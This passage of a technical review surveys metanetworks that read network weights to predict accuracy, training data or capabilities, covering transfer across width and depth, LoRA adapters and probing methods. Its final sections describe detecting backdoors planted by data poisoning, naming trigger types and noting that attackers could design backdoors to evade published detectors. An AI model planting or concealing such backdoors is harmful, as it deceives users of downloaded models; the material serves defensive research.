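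Only the weights of the ResNets in the last row changed, so they show how much the training recipe can matter. Weighted alpha isn't fitted to training examples, so it can't have learned a shortcut from them. The relation between the spectrum and accuracy must therefore have depended on how developers trained the networks, or on which ones they retrained.

The failure on the unseen starting model also seems to fit this explanation, but hyperparameters alone can't account for it. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues fine-tuned every starting model with the same two optimizers and the same 48 combinations of learning rate, weight penalty and batch size. A predictor that could infer these settings from any network's weights should have ranked the networks from the unseen starting model fairly well, unless the best settings differ greatly between starting models.

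A more likely reason is that the effects of fine-tuning can only be read by comparing the weights with their starting values. For example, a high learning rate moves the weights far from where they started. In a similar zoo, Falk and colleagues found that fine-tuned networks stayed far closer to their own starting model than the starting models were to one another. This movement is therefore probably hard to detect for a predictor that has not learned the network's starting weights. A metanetwork trained on networks fine-tuned from four starting models can learn the starting weights of those four, but not those of a fifth model missing from its training examples.

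Neither kind of trace explains the failure on larger transformers, because their eight starting models all appeared in training and their fine-tuning settings came from the same grid of 96 combinations.

### No constraint on the encoder at new sizes

Ordinary graph metanetworks can give different predictions for two networks of different widths that compute the same function. For example, the two-neuron network from the first section computes y = 5h₁ − 4h₂. If we replace each hidden neuron with two copies and split its output weight equally between them, the output weights become 2.5, 2.5, −2 and −2, but y is unchanged.

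Suppose a metanetwork sums the squares of the output weights. It gets 25 + 16 = 41 for the original and 6.25 + 6.25 + 4 + 4 = 20.5 for the wider copy. Training only on networks of one width doesn't prevent this discrepancy.

Ma and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each weight by the number of inputs to its layer and replacing sums with averages. The output weights are then 10 and −8 in the original, and 10, 10, −8 and −8 in the copy, so the average square is 82 in both. The final prediction uses a separate average for each hidden layer, so it doesn't depend on width either.

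This still fails when the weight is split unevenly between the copies. If the two copies of h₁ have output weights of 4 and 1 instead of 2.5 each, y is the same, but the average square rises from 82 to 100. A stricter version, the matrix-product metanetwork, uses weights only to multiply the vectors of neighboring nodes, as the input network does. The messages from the two copies then add up to the same total however the weight is split. This version also guarantees that small changes to the weight matrices, measured by how much the changes can stretch an input, cause only small changes in the prediction.

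Ma and colleagues compared the unmodified, averaging and matrix-product versions on two accuracy-prediction datasets and two image-classification datasets. In the image tasks, each input network stores one image, and the metanetwork classifies that image. On all four datasets, the averaging version transferred to wider networks better than the unmodified one, and the matrix-product version did better still. All three were tested on the same wide networks, so differences in accuracy range, recipe or weight distribution can't explain the gaps between the versions.

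But an encoder's handling of size can't explain the failure on the unseen starting model, because size didn't change there. Averaging isn't a complete fix either. The version of H-GMN that Kalogeropoulos and colleagues ran on larger transformers already averages over rows, columns and whole matrices, and it still ranked them badly. That version did not rescale the weights by layer width or use only matrix products, so these stricter changes might have helped.

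### Weights that change with width

The wider networks may also differ from the examples in ways that no encoder can correct for. How their weights change with width depends on the rule that sets initialization and learning rates. Ma and colleagues compared the usual rule, standard parameterization, with maximal-update parameterization (μP), which keeps training similar across widths. If a network becomes four times as wide, standard parameterization halves the typical starting size of its output weights, while μP divides it by four. With the Adam optimizer, μP also makes the learning rate of hidden layers inversely proportional to their width.

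By design, the two rules agree at the small width used for training, so the metanetworks learned from the same distribution of networks in both cases. Only the wide test networks differed. Every metanetwork did much better on wide networks trained with μP. But only the matrix-product version kept an almost constant score across all widths, and only on μP networks, so neither the encoder nor the training rule was enough alone.

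The distribution of weights may not explain the whole gap between the two rules. Under μP, the best learning rate stays nearly the same across widths, so a predictor that relies on traces of the learning rate in the weights would also transfer across widths. The two rules may also produce wide networks with different ranges of accuracy.

Ma and colleagues prove that, for fully connected networks, the expected error of the matrix-product version approaches a constant as width grows, though that constant may be large. The proof assumes that the networks use μP and, if they have more than one hidden layer, that this kind of metanetwork can represent the target quantity. It also assumes that the wide networks were trained with the same optimizer, on the same data and for the same number of steps as the narrow ones, which is rarely true of models from a public repository.

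A change in weight distribution is a less obvious explanation for failure on the larger vision transformers. The networks were cut from a wide parent, so their initial weights mostly don't vary with width as they usually would. However, the cutting kept the channels with the largest weights, so the smallest networks probably began with larger weights on average than the full-size ones. This may have produced a different shift that separately pretrained models would not have.

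### Too little variety in the zoo

Training on more varied networks should help a predictor separate general signs of quality from those that hold only for some kinds of network. On the mixed zoo of Lim and colleagues, training on 1,500 networks of all widths worked better than training on about 11,000 of the narrowest ones. Poor transfer to a new starting model is also less surprising when the training set covers only four starting models.

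But Ma and colleagues trained a predictor on networks of a single width, and it still transferred to much wider ones. Kozyra and Bronstein trained several metanetworks on the same architectures, and one ranked unseen architectures far better than the rest. Horwitz and colleagues' linear model even got worse on its original model tree when they added networks from other trees to its training data.

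Varied training examples and built-in constraints seem to be partly interchangeable. A metanetwork needs examples of several widths to learn how different widths relate, but one width may be enough if the right rule is built in. No comparable rule exists for relating separate pretraining runs, so including more starting models in the training examples may be the best available remedy, although nobody has shown how many are needed.

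### Converting and forecasting weights

In two other tasks, a metanetwork must also handle unfamiliar networks, but it outputs weights. *CrossGMN* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) converts a trained network, the teacher, into a smaller one with a different architecture, the student. Its metanetwork takes the teacher and a rough student made by pruning the teacher. It joins their parameter graphs with extra edges, passes messages across both graphs, and adds a correction to the student's weights. The student then trains to match the teacher's outputs, which is called distillation.

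Dayan and colleagues measured the benefit by distilling the uncorrected student until it stopped improving, then counting the steps the corrected student took to reach the same level. A speed-up of 2 means half as many steps, and 1 means no benefit. A corrected student that didn't reach that level within the allowed steps counted as 0.

In one experiment, the teachers were fully connected CIFAR-10 classifiers, and the student always had one hidden layer of eight neurons. CrossGMN was trained on four teacher architectures and tested on two others.

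| Teacher's hidden layers | In training? | Median speed-up | Teachers with a speed-up above 1 | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | yes | 1.28 | 60% | 12% |
| 16, 16 | yes | 1.07 | 55% | 14% |
| 32 | yes | 1.40 | 65% | 6% |
| 32, 32 | yes | 1.54 | 66% | 10% |
| 64 | no | 1.38 | 61% | 11% |
| 16, 16, 16, 16 | no | 0.87 | 41% | 17% |

The median was 1.28 over all familiar teachers and 1.06 over the unseen ones, but the second figure combines very different results for wider and deeper teachers. CrossGMN helped about as much with a teacher twice as wide as any in training as it did with the familiar 32-neuron teacher, whereas its correction slowed distillation for the typical deeper teacher.

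The method transferred better to a new dataset. Dayan and colleagues trained it on small networks that each store one MNIST image as a function from pixel position to brightness, then applied it to networks storing Fashion MNIST images. For three changes of architecture, the median speed-up fell from 5.20 to 2.18, from 4.07 to 3.09 and from 8.89 to 3.78.

These speed-ups can't be converted into a τ, and the task is easier in several ways than predicting accuracy. The pruned student already contains much of the answer, so a correction of zero would give a speed-up of 1. In one MNIST setting, the median speed-up was still 3.18 without edges between teacher and student, compared with 5.20 for the full method. The student's architecture is always familiar, and distillation can use data to repair mistakes. Each result also compares two students of the same teacher, so CrossGMN never has to place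 different teachers on a common scale.

In another way the task is harder than predicting accuracy, because the eight-neuron student has 24,674 weights that have to work together. An accuracy predictor outputs one number and can rank networks fairly well using any feature that happens to correlate with quality. A trace of the learning rate might be enough for that, but it would help little in setting thousands of weights.

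Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Training with Neuron Interaction and Nowcasting Networks*, used a graph metanetwork to forecast a network's future weights during training. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues single out this forecaster, mentioned earlier, for its range, because the largest network it was tested on had about 70 times as many weights as the largest it was trained on. An accuracy predictor may not transfer to such large networks, because it lacks two advantages the forecaster has. Weights change little over a short stretch of training, so the current weights are already a reasonable forecast. Ordinary training also continues after each forecast and can correct its errors.

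### What is known about depth

CrossGMN's result on four-layer teachers is the most direct test of greater depth, though its task differs from performance prediction. The teachers' unfamiliar depth may not fully explain the result. Among teachers with 16 neurons per layer, the speed-up fell from 1.28 with one hidden layer to 1.07 with two, even though training included both kinds. With 32 neurons per layer, it rose from 1.40 to 1.54. Narrow four-layer teachers may therefore be hard to convert even for a metanetwork trained on them. A fair test would require training a second metanetwork on such teachers for comparison.

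Tests of accuracy prediction have not isolated the effect of depth. The 32-layer ResNets in the 2020 tests also differed from the four-layer training networks in having skip connections, color images and far more weights. The mixed zoos of Lim and colleagues and of Kofinas and colleagues included every test depth in training, as did the transformer zoo of Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, whose networks have 6 to 12 blocks. Every architecture in the transformer zoo with more than 60 million parameters has at least nine blocks and 704 channels, so the larger test networks are both deep and wide.

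Graph metanetworks may struggle with deeper networks because a fixed number of message-passing rounds covers a smaller part of them. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues found that 16 rounds were no better than eight on tiny MNIST transformers, where the most distant nodes are 16 edges apart, so incomplete coverage may not matter much. But the training and test networks all had the same depth, so it is unclear whether eight rounds would be enough for networks twice as deep.

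Adding a residual block whose last weights are all zero deepens a network without changing its function. Ma and colleagues consider it unclear whether simple changes to a metanetwork could make its predictions ignore such additions. For example, an encoder that averages over layers would include the useless block in its average. The block also would not look much like one in a deeper network trained from scratch. μP does not help, because it only relates networks of different widths.

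### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A suitable model zoo would vary width, depth, starting model and training recipe independently, with the same recipes in every group. Researchers would then run several metanetworks through the same series of tests, each of which removes some of the possible causes of failure.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a drop in performance would point to |
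|---|---|---|
| Training networks and hand-widened copies | Function, accuracy and recipe | The encoder's handling of size |
| Small and large networks with matched accuracies | Range of accuracies | Any cause except the accuracy range |
| Networks from mixed recipes and from a single recipe | Width, depth and starting model | Reliance on recipe traces |
| Wide networks trained with μP and with the standard rule, matched for accuracy | Encoder and training examples | The weights' distribution or recipe traces |
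| Zoos with eight, four, two or one starting models | Number of training networks | Too little variety |

Ma and colleagues made the comparison with hand-widened copies, and their modified metanetworks behaved as the theory predicts. The same comparison would work for depth, using copies deepened with residual blocks that add zero to their input.

Recipe traces are the hardest to rule out, because networks with exactly the same recipe may differ too little to rank. The backdoor study by Kalogeropoulos and colleagues suggests a way around this. They paired each poisoned network with a clean twin and kept both on the same side of the train-test split. For accuracy prediction, one twin could instead be trained on images with some wrong labels. The predictor would then have to pick the better twin without any clue from the hyperparameters. It might still learn to detect wrong labels specifically,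 so the test pairs should include another kind of damage, such as missing training images.

Researchers should hold out each starting model in turn, since the existing result rests on a single held-out model. They should also give a second version of each predictor the difference between the fine-tuned and starting weights. If this version accurately ranked networks fine-tuned from unseen starting models, it would mean that good fine-tuning leaves similar traces whatever the starting model, and that the original predictors failed because they could not separate those traces from the starting weights. Some of these tests would need no new networks, because the transformer zoo of varying sizes already contains descendants of eight public starting models.

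## Whether the capabilities of large language models can be read from their weights

The learned accuracy predictors described so far all took image classifiers as input. Two lines of work have handled much larger models by choosing an easier setting, in which every input network is fine-tuned from the same model. One reads LoRA adapters, and the other probes a single layer.

### Predicting accuracy from a LoRA adapter

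LoRA fine-tuning leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W + UVᵀ

If W is an n × m matrix, then U is n × r and V is m × r, where r, the adapter's rank, is small. With n = m = 4,096 and r = 8, U and V together contain 65,536 numbers, while W contains almost 17 million.

In *Learning on LoRAs*, Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) trained metanetworks that take only U and V as input. Using adapters removes two obstacles described in earlier sections. All the adapters modify the same base model, so its neurons stay in the same order. An adapter also contains the exact change that fine-tuning made to the weights, so the metanetwork doesn't need the starting weights.

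Adapters have their own symmetry, because different stored weights can produce the same update. For example, a rank-1 adapter with U = (2, 1) and V = (3, −1) produces the update UVᵀ, whose rows are (6, −2) and (3, −1). Doubling U and halving V changes all four stored numbers but leaves the update the same. At higher ranks, U can be multiplied on the right by any invertible r × r matrix R without changing the update, as long as V is multiplied on the right by the inverse transpose of R.

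To test accuracy prediction, Putterman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, 2,000 times on ARC, a set of science questions. Each run used random hyperparameters and questions from a random subset of 19 sources. For held-out adapters, the metanetworks then predicted the accuracy on the ARC-Challenge test questions, the loss on validation data, and which of the 19 sources the run had used.

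| What the metanetwork takes in | Test accuracy, R² | Validation loss, R² | Sources identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| U and V as stored | 0.107 | 0.113 | 51.6% |
| U and V, rotated to match a reference adapter | 0.965 | 0.821 | 55.0% |
| Singular values of UVᵀ | 0.983 | 0.999 | 55.1% |
| All entries of UVᵀ | 0.981 | 0.987 | 62.5% |
| U and V, through layers with the symmetry built in | 0.987 | 0.998 | 60.5% |

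The last row is GL-net, the paper's own design. It multiplies U and V by learned matrices that shrink each to about 32 rows, then multiplies the results together. The product is a small matrix that doesn't depend on how the adapter splits its update between U and V. An ordinary fully connected network makes the prediction from these small matrices.

An R² of 0.987 for a language model's benchmark accuracy is impressive, but the third row suggests that the size of the update may be enough to predict accuracy almost as well. The metanetwork in that row had an R² of 0.983 using only the singular values, which are the factors by which the update stretches its inputs. They measure the update's size but not its direction. In the rank-1 example, the only singular value is about 7.07, and it stays the same if every entry of U changes sign. The metanetwork therefore receives the same input for an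 adapter and its exact opposite, even though, as Putterman and colleagues point out, such a sign change can destroy the fine-tuned model's performance.

Ordinary training doesn't produce such opposites, so the metanetwork never had to detect them. It may have learned only how the size of an update relates to accuracy in this collection. Learning rates and training lengths affect that size, and no predictor in the comparison used only the hyperparameters. The weak results for data sources fit this explanation, since the metanetworks could estimate how well a run had gone but could barely identify its training data.

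Putterman and colleagues' experiments on image generators separate the two kinds of information more clearly. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, 2,046 times on different subsets of ten image classes, with the same hyperparameters each time. A metanetwork given the adapters' singular values predicted the number of classes correctly for 73.1% of adapters, but predicted whether a particular class was present with only 65.6% accuracy. GL-net scored 46.8% and 90.4% on the same two tasks. The size of an update therefore reveals more about how much data a run used, and its direction reveals more about which data. The ARC sources used for the language models may have been harder to identify because they all supply questions for the same kind of test, whereas the ten image classes are very dissimilar.

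GL-net also predicted how well images from 3,900 other Stable Diffusion adapters matched their prompts. Its τ was 0.695, so it ordered about 85% of pairs of adapters correctly. The paper gives no τ for the language model, and the high R² there could come partly from separating failed runs from successful ones.

### The base model never changed

All 2,000 language-model adapters modify the same Qwen2 model and were trained on questions from ARC. The held-out adapters are therefore new training runs with the same base model and source of questions. Putterman and colleagues leave transfer to other base models and architectures for future work.

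Metanetworks trained on rank-4 Stable Diffusion adapters, each fine-tuned on pictures of one celebrity, were tested on predicting attributes such as facial hair from adapters of rank 1 to 32. GL-net and the metanetwork that takes in all entries of UVᵀ did almost as well on most new ranks as on rank 4, but worse on rank 1. The metanetwork based on singular values transferred poorly. Changing the rank alters how an adapter stores its update and how complex the update can be, but not which weights it modifies.

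A new base model would be a far bigger change. GL-net's learned matrices are sized to fit each layer, so it cannot take adapters for a model of another width. It could take adapters for a separately pretrained model of the same architecture, but the two models' neurons would be in unrelated orders, and GL-net has no built-in symmetry for reordering them.

Metanetworks can process adapters for very large language models quickly. Putterman and colleagues timed theirs on adapters shaped for models of up to 175 billion weights, with one rank-4 update per layer. Even at the largest size, preparing and processing an adapter took seconds at most. The test measured only speed, so it doesn't show whether predictions would be accurate for models that large.

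### Probing a single layer

Horwitz and colleagues found that a linear model could read classifiers from one model tree but not from many. They also designed a metanetwork for larger models. A linear model needs a separate weight for each pair of input matrix entry and possible class. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix and 100 classes, that is 236 million weights, and Horwitz and colleagues say the number often exceeds a billion.

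Their alternative, ProbeX, learns a set of vectors, called probes, and multiplies the input network's weight matrix X by each of them:

prediction = T × sum over probes of Mₗ max(0, Vᵀ X uₗ)

Here uₗ is a probe and X uₗ is the layer's response to it. The matrix V, which is unrelated to the V of a LoRA adapter, is shared by all probes and maps each response to a shorter vector. Each probe's own small matrix Mₗ then transforms that vector, and T turns the sum of the results into a prediction. The probes and all three kinds of matrix are trained together, which takes under ten minutes per layer on one small GPU. For a LoRA adapter, ProbeX's input is the update obtained by multiplying the adapter's two matrices.

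Horwitz and colleagues built a collection of 14,000 models from five model trees. They trained a separate ProbeX for each tree, plus a router that assigns each model to a tree. The main task was to identify which 50 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes an image classifier was trained on, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) reports newer scores on four of the trees, including scores for its own method, MVProbe, which probes a matrix from more than one direction. SupViT, MAE and DINO are vision transformers from three different pretraining runs.

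| Method | ResNet | SupViT | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 55.2% | 55.8% | 54.8% | 55.7% |
| ProbeGen | 78.3% | 78.5% | 70.7% | 61.3% |
| ProbeX | 81.6% | 88.1% | 77.1% | 72.5% |
| ProbeX, four times larger | 87.2% | 90.3% | 77.3% | 73.3% |
| MVProbe | 92.2% | 92.3% | 81.6% | 78.3% |

StatNN is barely better than guessing at identifying which classes a network learned, although it ranked networks by accuracy quite well in several earlier tests. A layer's statistics contain a lot of information about how training went but very little about the classes. Similarly, the size of a LoRA update mostly reflects how training went, while its direction mostly reflects what the model learned.

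A list of the classes a model was trained on is closer to what most people mean by capabilities than a single accuracy figure. Horwitz and colleagues use such lists as a proxy for the concepts a model can recognise or generate. They also trained ProbeX to match fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion with text descriptions of their training data, and it was right 89.8% of the time. But knowing that a classifier was trained on pictures of otters doesn't tell us how well it recognises them.

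These scores also apply only within a tree. MAE and DINO have the same architecture, but each needs its own ProbeX because they were pretrained separately. None of the trees in the table contains language models.

### The argument from limited transfer

Someone who wants to assess a newly pretrained language model needs more than a ranking of fine-tuned versions of an old one. Three claims suggest that no learned predictor can yet be relied on for this:

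1. Learned predictors need hundreds or thousands of networks of known performance.
2. Independently pretrained large language models are few.
3. Predictors trained on small networks, or on descendants of other pretraining runs, have not transferred reliably.

If the first two claims are true, researchers cannot train a general predictor on large language models. If the third is also true, they have no good reason to trust one trained on substitutes. In that case, present evidence doesn't support a general method for reading capabilities from weights, though such a method could still be possible in principle.

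The first claim is too strong for networks that closely resemble one another. Falk and colleagues needed snapshots of only about 70 ResNet-18s to fit an accurate linear predictor, because an encoder trained without accuracy labels had already extracted most of the relevant information from the weights. However, those ResNets shared an architecture and a dataset. Seventy language models from different developers would differ in architecture, data, tokenizer (the program that splits text into the units a model reads) and training method, so a predictor would probably need more examples.

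Saved snapshots of a few pretraining runs could supply thousands more examples. But a predictor that had only learned from these snapshots to estimate how long a model had been trained could not compare two finished models.

Formulas that need no examples, such as spectral measures, also get around the first claim, but their scores on published language models could come almost entirely from differences in model size.

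Public repositories hold over a million models, but half of those that Horwitz and colleagues analysed belong to 20 trees, each made up of a base model and the models derived from it. That half therefore provides only about 20 examples for learning how differences in pretraining affect capabilities.

Small language models are also poor substitutes because weak models all score about 25%, the same as guessing, on a hard test with four possible answers per question. A predictor trained on them would have no differences in accuracy to learn from, and small models often lack the abilities people most want to detect in a large model. Predicting the loss on ordinary text would avoid this problem, but someone would still have to relate that loss to particular abilities.

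### What descendants of one base model can show

The most practical response is to train a separate predictor for each popular base model instead of one general predictor. Each of these models has plenty of fine-tuned versions to serve as training examples, and the LoRA results show that prediction can work very well in this setting.

A predictor trained on fine-tuned versions of a single base model could help someone choose among hundreds of such versions, but it could not assess the base model itself. A fine-tuned version's score on a science test depends on the base model's abilities and on what fine-tuning changed. Only the changes vary across the training examples, so the predictor cannot learn how the base model's abilities affect the score.

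Even for descendants of the base model, the published test is narrow. A stronger test would use descendants fine-tuned on many kinds of data, such as medical text, computer code and conversations, and would evaluate the predictor on kinds left out of its training. The predictor would also have to estimate abilities that fine-tuning didn't target, for example whether training on conversations had made a model worse at arithmetic. The size of an update would predict ability much less reliably among these models, because two equally large updates could have opposite effects on the same ability.

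Public descendants would also need labels, so researchers would have to run the benchmark on every model in the training set. This is worthwhile only if the finished predictor replaces many more benchmark runs than its training required.

The next step would be to train a predictor on adapters from several base models with the same architecture and test it on adapters from another such model. The predictor might not transfer, since the best metanetwork for vision transformers had a τ of only 0.20 when tested on a held-out starting model. But that metanetwork read the fine-tuned weights without the starting weights, whereas an adapter contains only the change made by fine-tuning. Success would be good evidence that fine-tuning leaves similar traces in separately pretrained models.

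### What a family trained under μP can show

Ma and colleagues found an exception to the third claim, since their best metanetwork transferred to much wider networks trained under μP. Developers already use μP to find good hyperparameters on small models and reuse them on a large one. That search involves training many small models and measuring their performance, so it also produces a small model zoo.

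A developer could train a metanetwork on this zoo and apply it to the large model, but several conditions of the original result would probably not hold. The guarantee covers fully connected networks, whereas large language models are transformers. Large models are also usually both deeper and wider than small ones, and developers usually train them on more text.

Ma and colleagues argue that some such condition is unavoidable, because if the training of wide networks is unrelated to that of narrow ones, nothing learned from the narrow ones can transfer, whatever the metanetwork's design. The condition limits outsiders' use of the method, since a person who downloads one large model usually doesn't have the small models from the same hyperparameter search.

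The developer does have smaller models, but can also plot their loss against their size and extend the curve. A metanetwork would have to predict the large model's performance better than this curve does. The most useful test would include some large models whose training went wrong in ways the curve doesn't predict.

### Whether learned probes avoid the problem of size

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues could process vision transformers of up to 86 million weights on one GPU, and they acknowledge that their method needs further improvement for models with billions. Some open-weight language models have about a trillion weights, nearly 12,000 times as many as the largest of those vision transformers. Han and colleagues list scaling to large models among the field's open questions.

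The memory and time that the hierarchical metanetwork needs grow in proportion to the number of weights it takes in. For a 21.7-million-weight transformer, its lighter version needed 13.2 GiB of memory for a training step and 0.227 seconds for a prediction. At the same rate, a training step on a trillion-weight model would need about 600,000 GiB, the memory of roughly 9,500 GPUs of the type used. A prediction would take about three hours on a single GPU, if one had enough memory. Storing a thousand models of this size as training examples would take about two million gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

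Other encoders need substantially fewer computing resources. The encoder that Falk and colleagues trained on public models processes the weights in short windows, and ProbeX reads only one layer of each model.

ProbeGen, the method of *Deep Linear Probe Generators*, feeds learned inputs through the whole input network and bases its prediction on the outputs instead of reading the weights directly. The order of the hidden neurons doesn't affect the outputs, so it doesn't affect the prediction either, and the metanetwork need not grow with the input network. In the table of class-prediction scores above, ProbeGen had only a single layer to work from, so its low scores there are weak evidence of how well it works on complete networks.

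Whole-network probes would face three difficulties with language models. The first is that the probes and outputs must mean the same thing in every model. Two language models with different tokenizers split the same sentence differently and assign probabilities to different lists of words and word fragments. Writing the probes as ordinary text would help, but training can't adjust text as smoothly as a vector of numbers.

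Another difficulty, which Ma and colleagues raise, is that probes can miss whatever the chosen inputs don't expose. Probes that work well on the training models may not reveal an ability that none of those models had.

Finally, feeding inputs through a model and examining the outputs is very close to testing it. A predictor that estimates a benchmark score from 100 probes should therefore be compared with asking the model 100 questions from the benchmark, which requires no training examples and works on a new base model. To improve on this, the predictor would have to give a better estimate from the same number of inputs, on models from a pretraining run it wasn't trained on.

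### When reading the weights adds something to running the model

Anyone with a language model's complete weights and the necessary hardware can run it. Its benchmark score depends partly on things that the weight file doesn't contain, such as the prompt's wording, the tools available and the time allowed for each problem, and testing the model directly allows all of these to be varied.

Reading the weights can still save time when there are many candidates and each test is slow. Putterman and colleagues note that scoring one of their image generators in the usual way took 660 passes through the model, while GL-net needed one quick pass over the generator's adapter. For a repository with thousands of adapters for the same base model, a rough ranking could reduce how many need a full test. Errors in the ranking would matter less because the top-ranked adapters would still be fully tested.

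The more important case is behaviour that tests are unlikely to trigger, such as a backdoor or an ability that a model shows only after a particular prompt. More test questions may not reveal it, but the weights must contain whatever produces it.

### Detecting backdoors

The backdoor study by Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, mentioned at the start, shows how well this can work under favorable conditions. It used three triggers on ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10: a white patch in the corner, the same patch blended in faintly, and a slight warping of the whole image. The table gives the share of pairs of one poisoned and one clean network in which the metanetwork scored the poisoned network higher; guessing would give 50%.

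| Metanetwork | White patch | Faint patch | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Flat graph metanetwork | 97.7% | 45.4% | 55.3% |
| Hierarchical, message passing | 89.6% | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Hierarchical, graph transformer | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

StatNN's scores show that these attacks leave traces even in simple layer statistics. This may be partly because the attacker altered and relabelled between 5% and 50% of the training images, and a network trained on so many wrong labels might look unusual even without a trigger. Wrong labels can't be the whole explanation, because all three attacks relabel images in the same way and the best metanetwork could still tell the attacks apart, with an average F1 score of 0.956 (F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of detections that are correct, and 1 is perfect). An attack that altered far fewer images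 would probably be harder to detect.

False alarms would also matter more in practice than in this test, where about 9% of the networks were poisoned. On the faint patch, the best metanetwork caught every poisoned network, and its F1 score of 0.981 implies that it wrongly flagged about 0.4% of the clean ones. If only one in 1,000 downloaded models had a backdoor, the same error rate would produce about four false alarms for every backdoored model caught. This would be acceptable if each alarm only led to a closer inspection, but not if a repository deleted every flagged model.

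The metanetworks were trained on the same attacks and architecture they were tested on, so the results don't show whether a detector would recognise a new kind of trigger, let alone a poisoned network of another architecture. Accuracy predictors did badly on a new starting model, so detectors should be tested on one too. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues warn that a model that passes the check may still be unsafe, and that attackers could use a published detector to design backdoors that evade it.

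LoRA adapters would make a comparable experiment on language models practical. Researchers could fine-tune one base model a few thousand times, planting a hidden trigger in half of the adapters and pairing each with a clean adapter trained with the same data and hyperparameters. They could then test a detector on types of trigger held out of its training, and afterwards on a held-out base model. A detector that worked for only one popular base model would still be useful, because that model may have thousands of public descendants and nobody can test each of them for every possible trigger.
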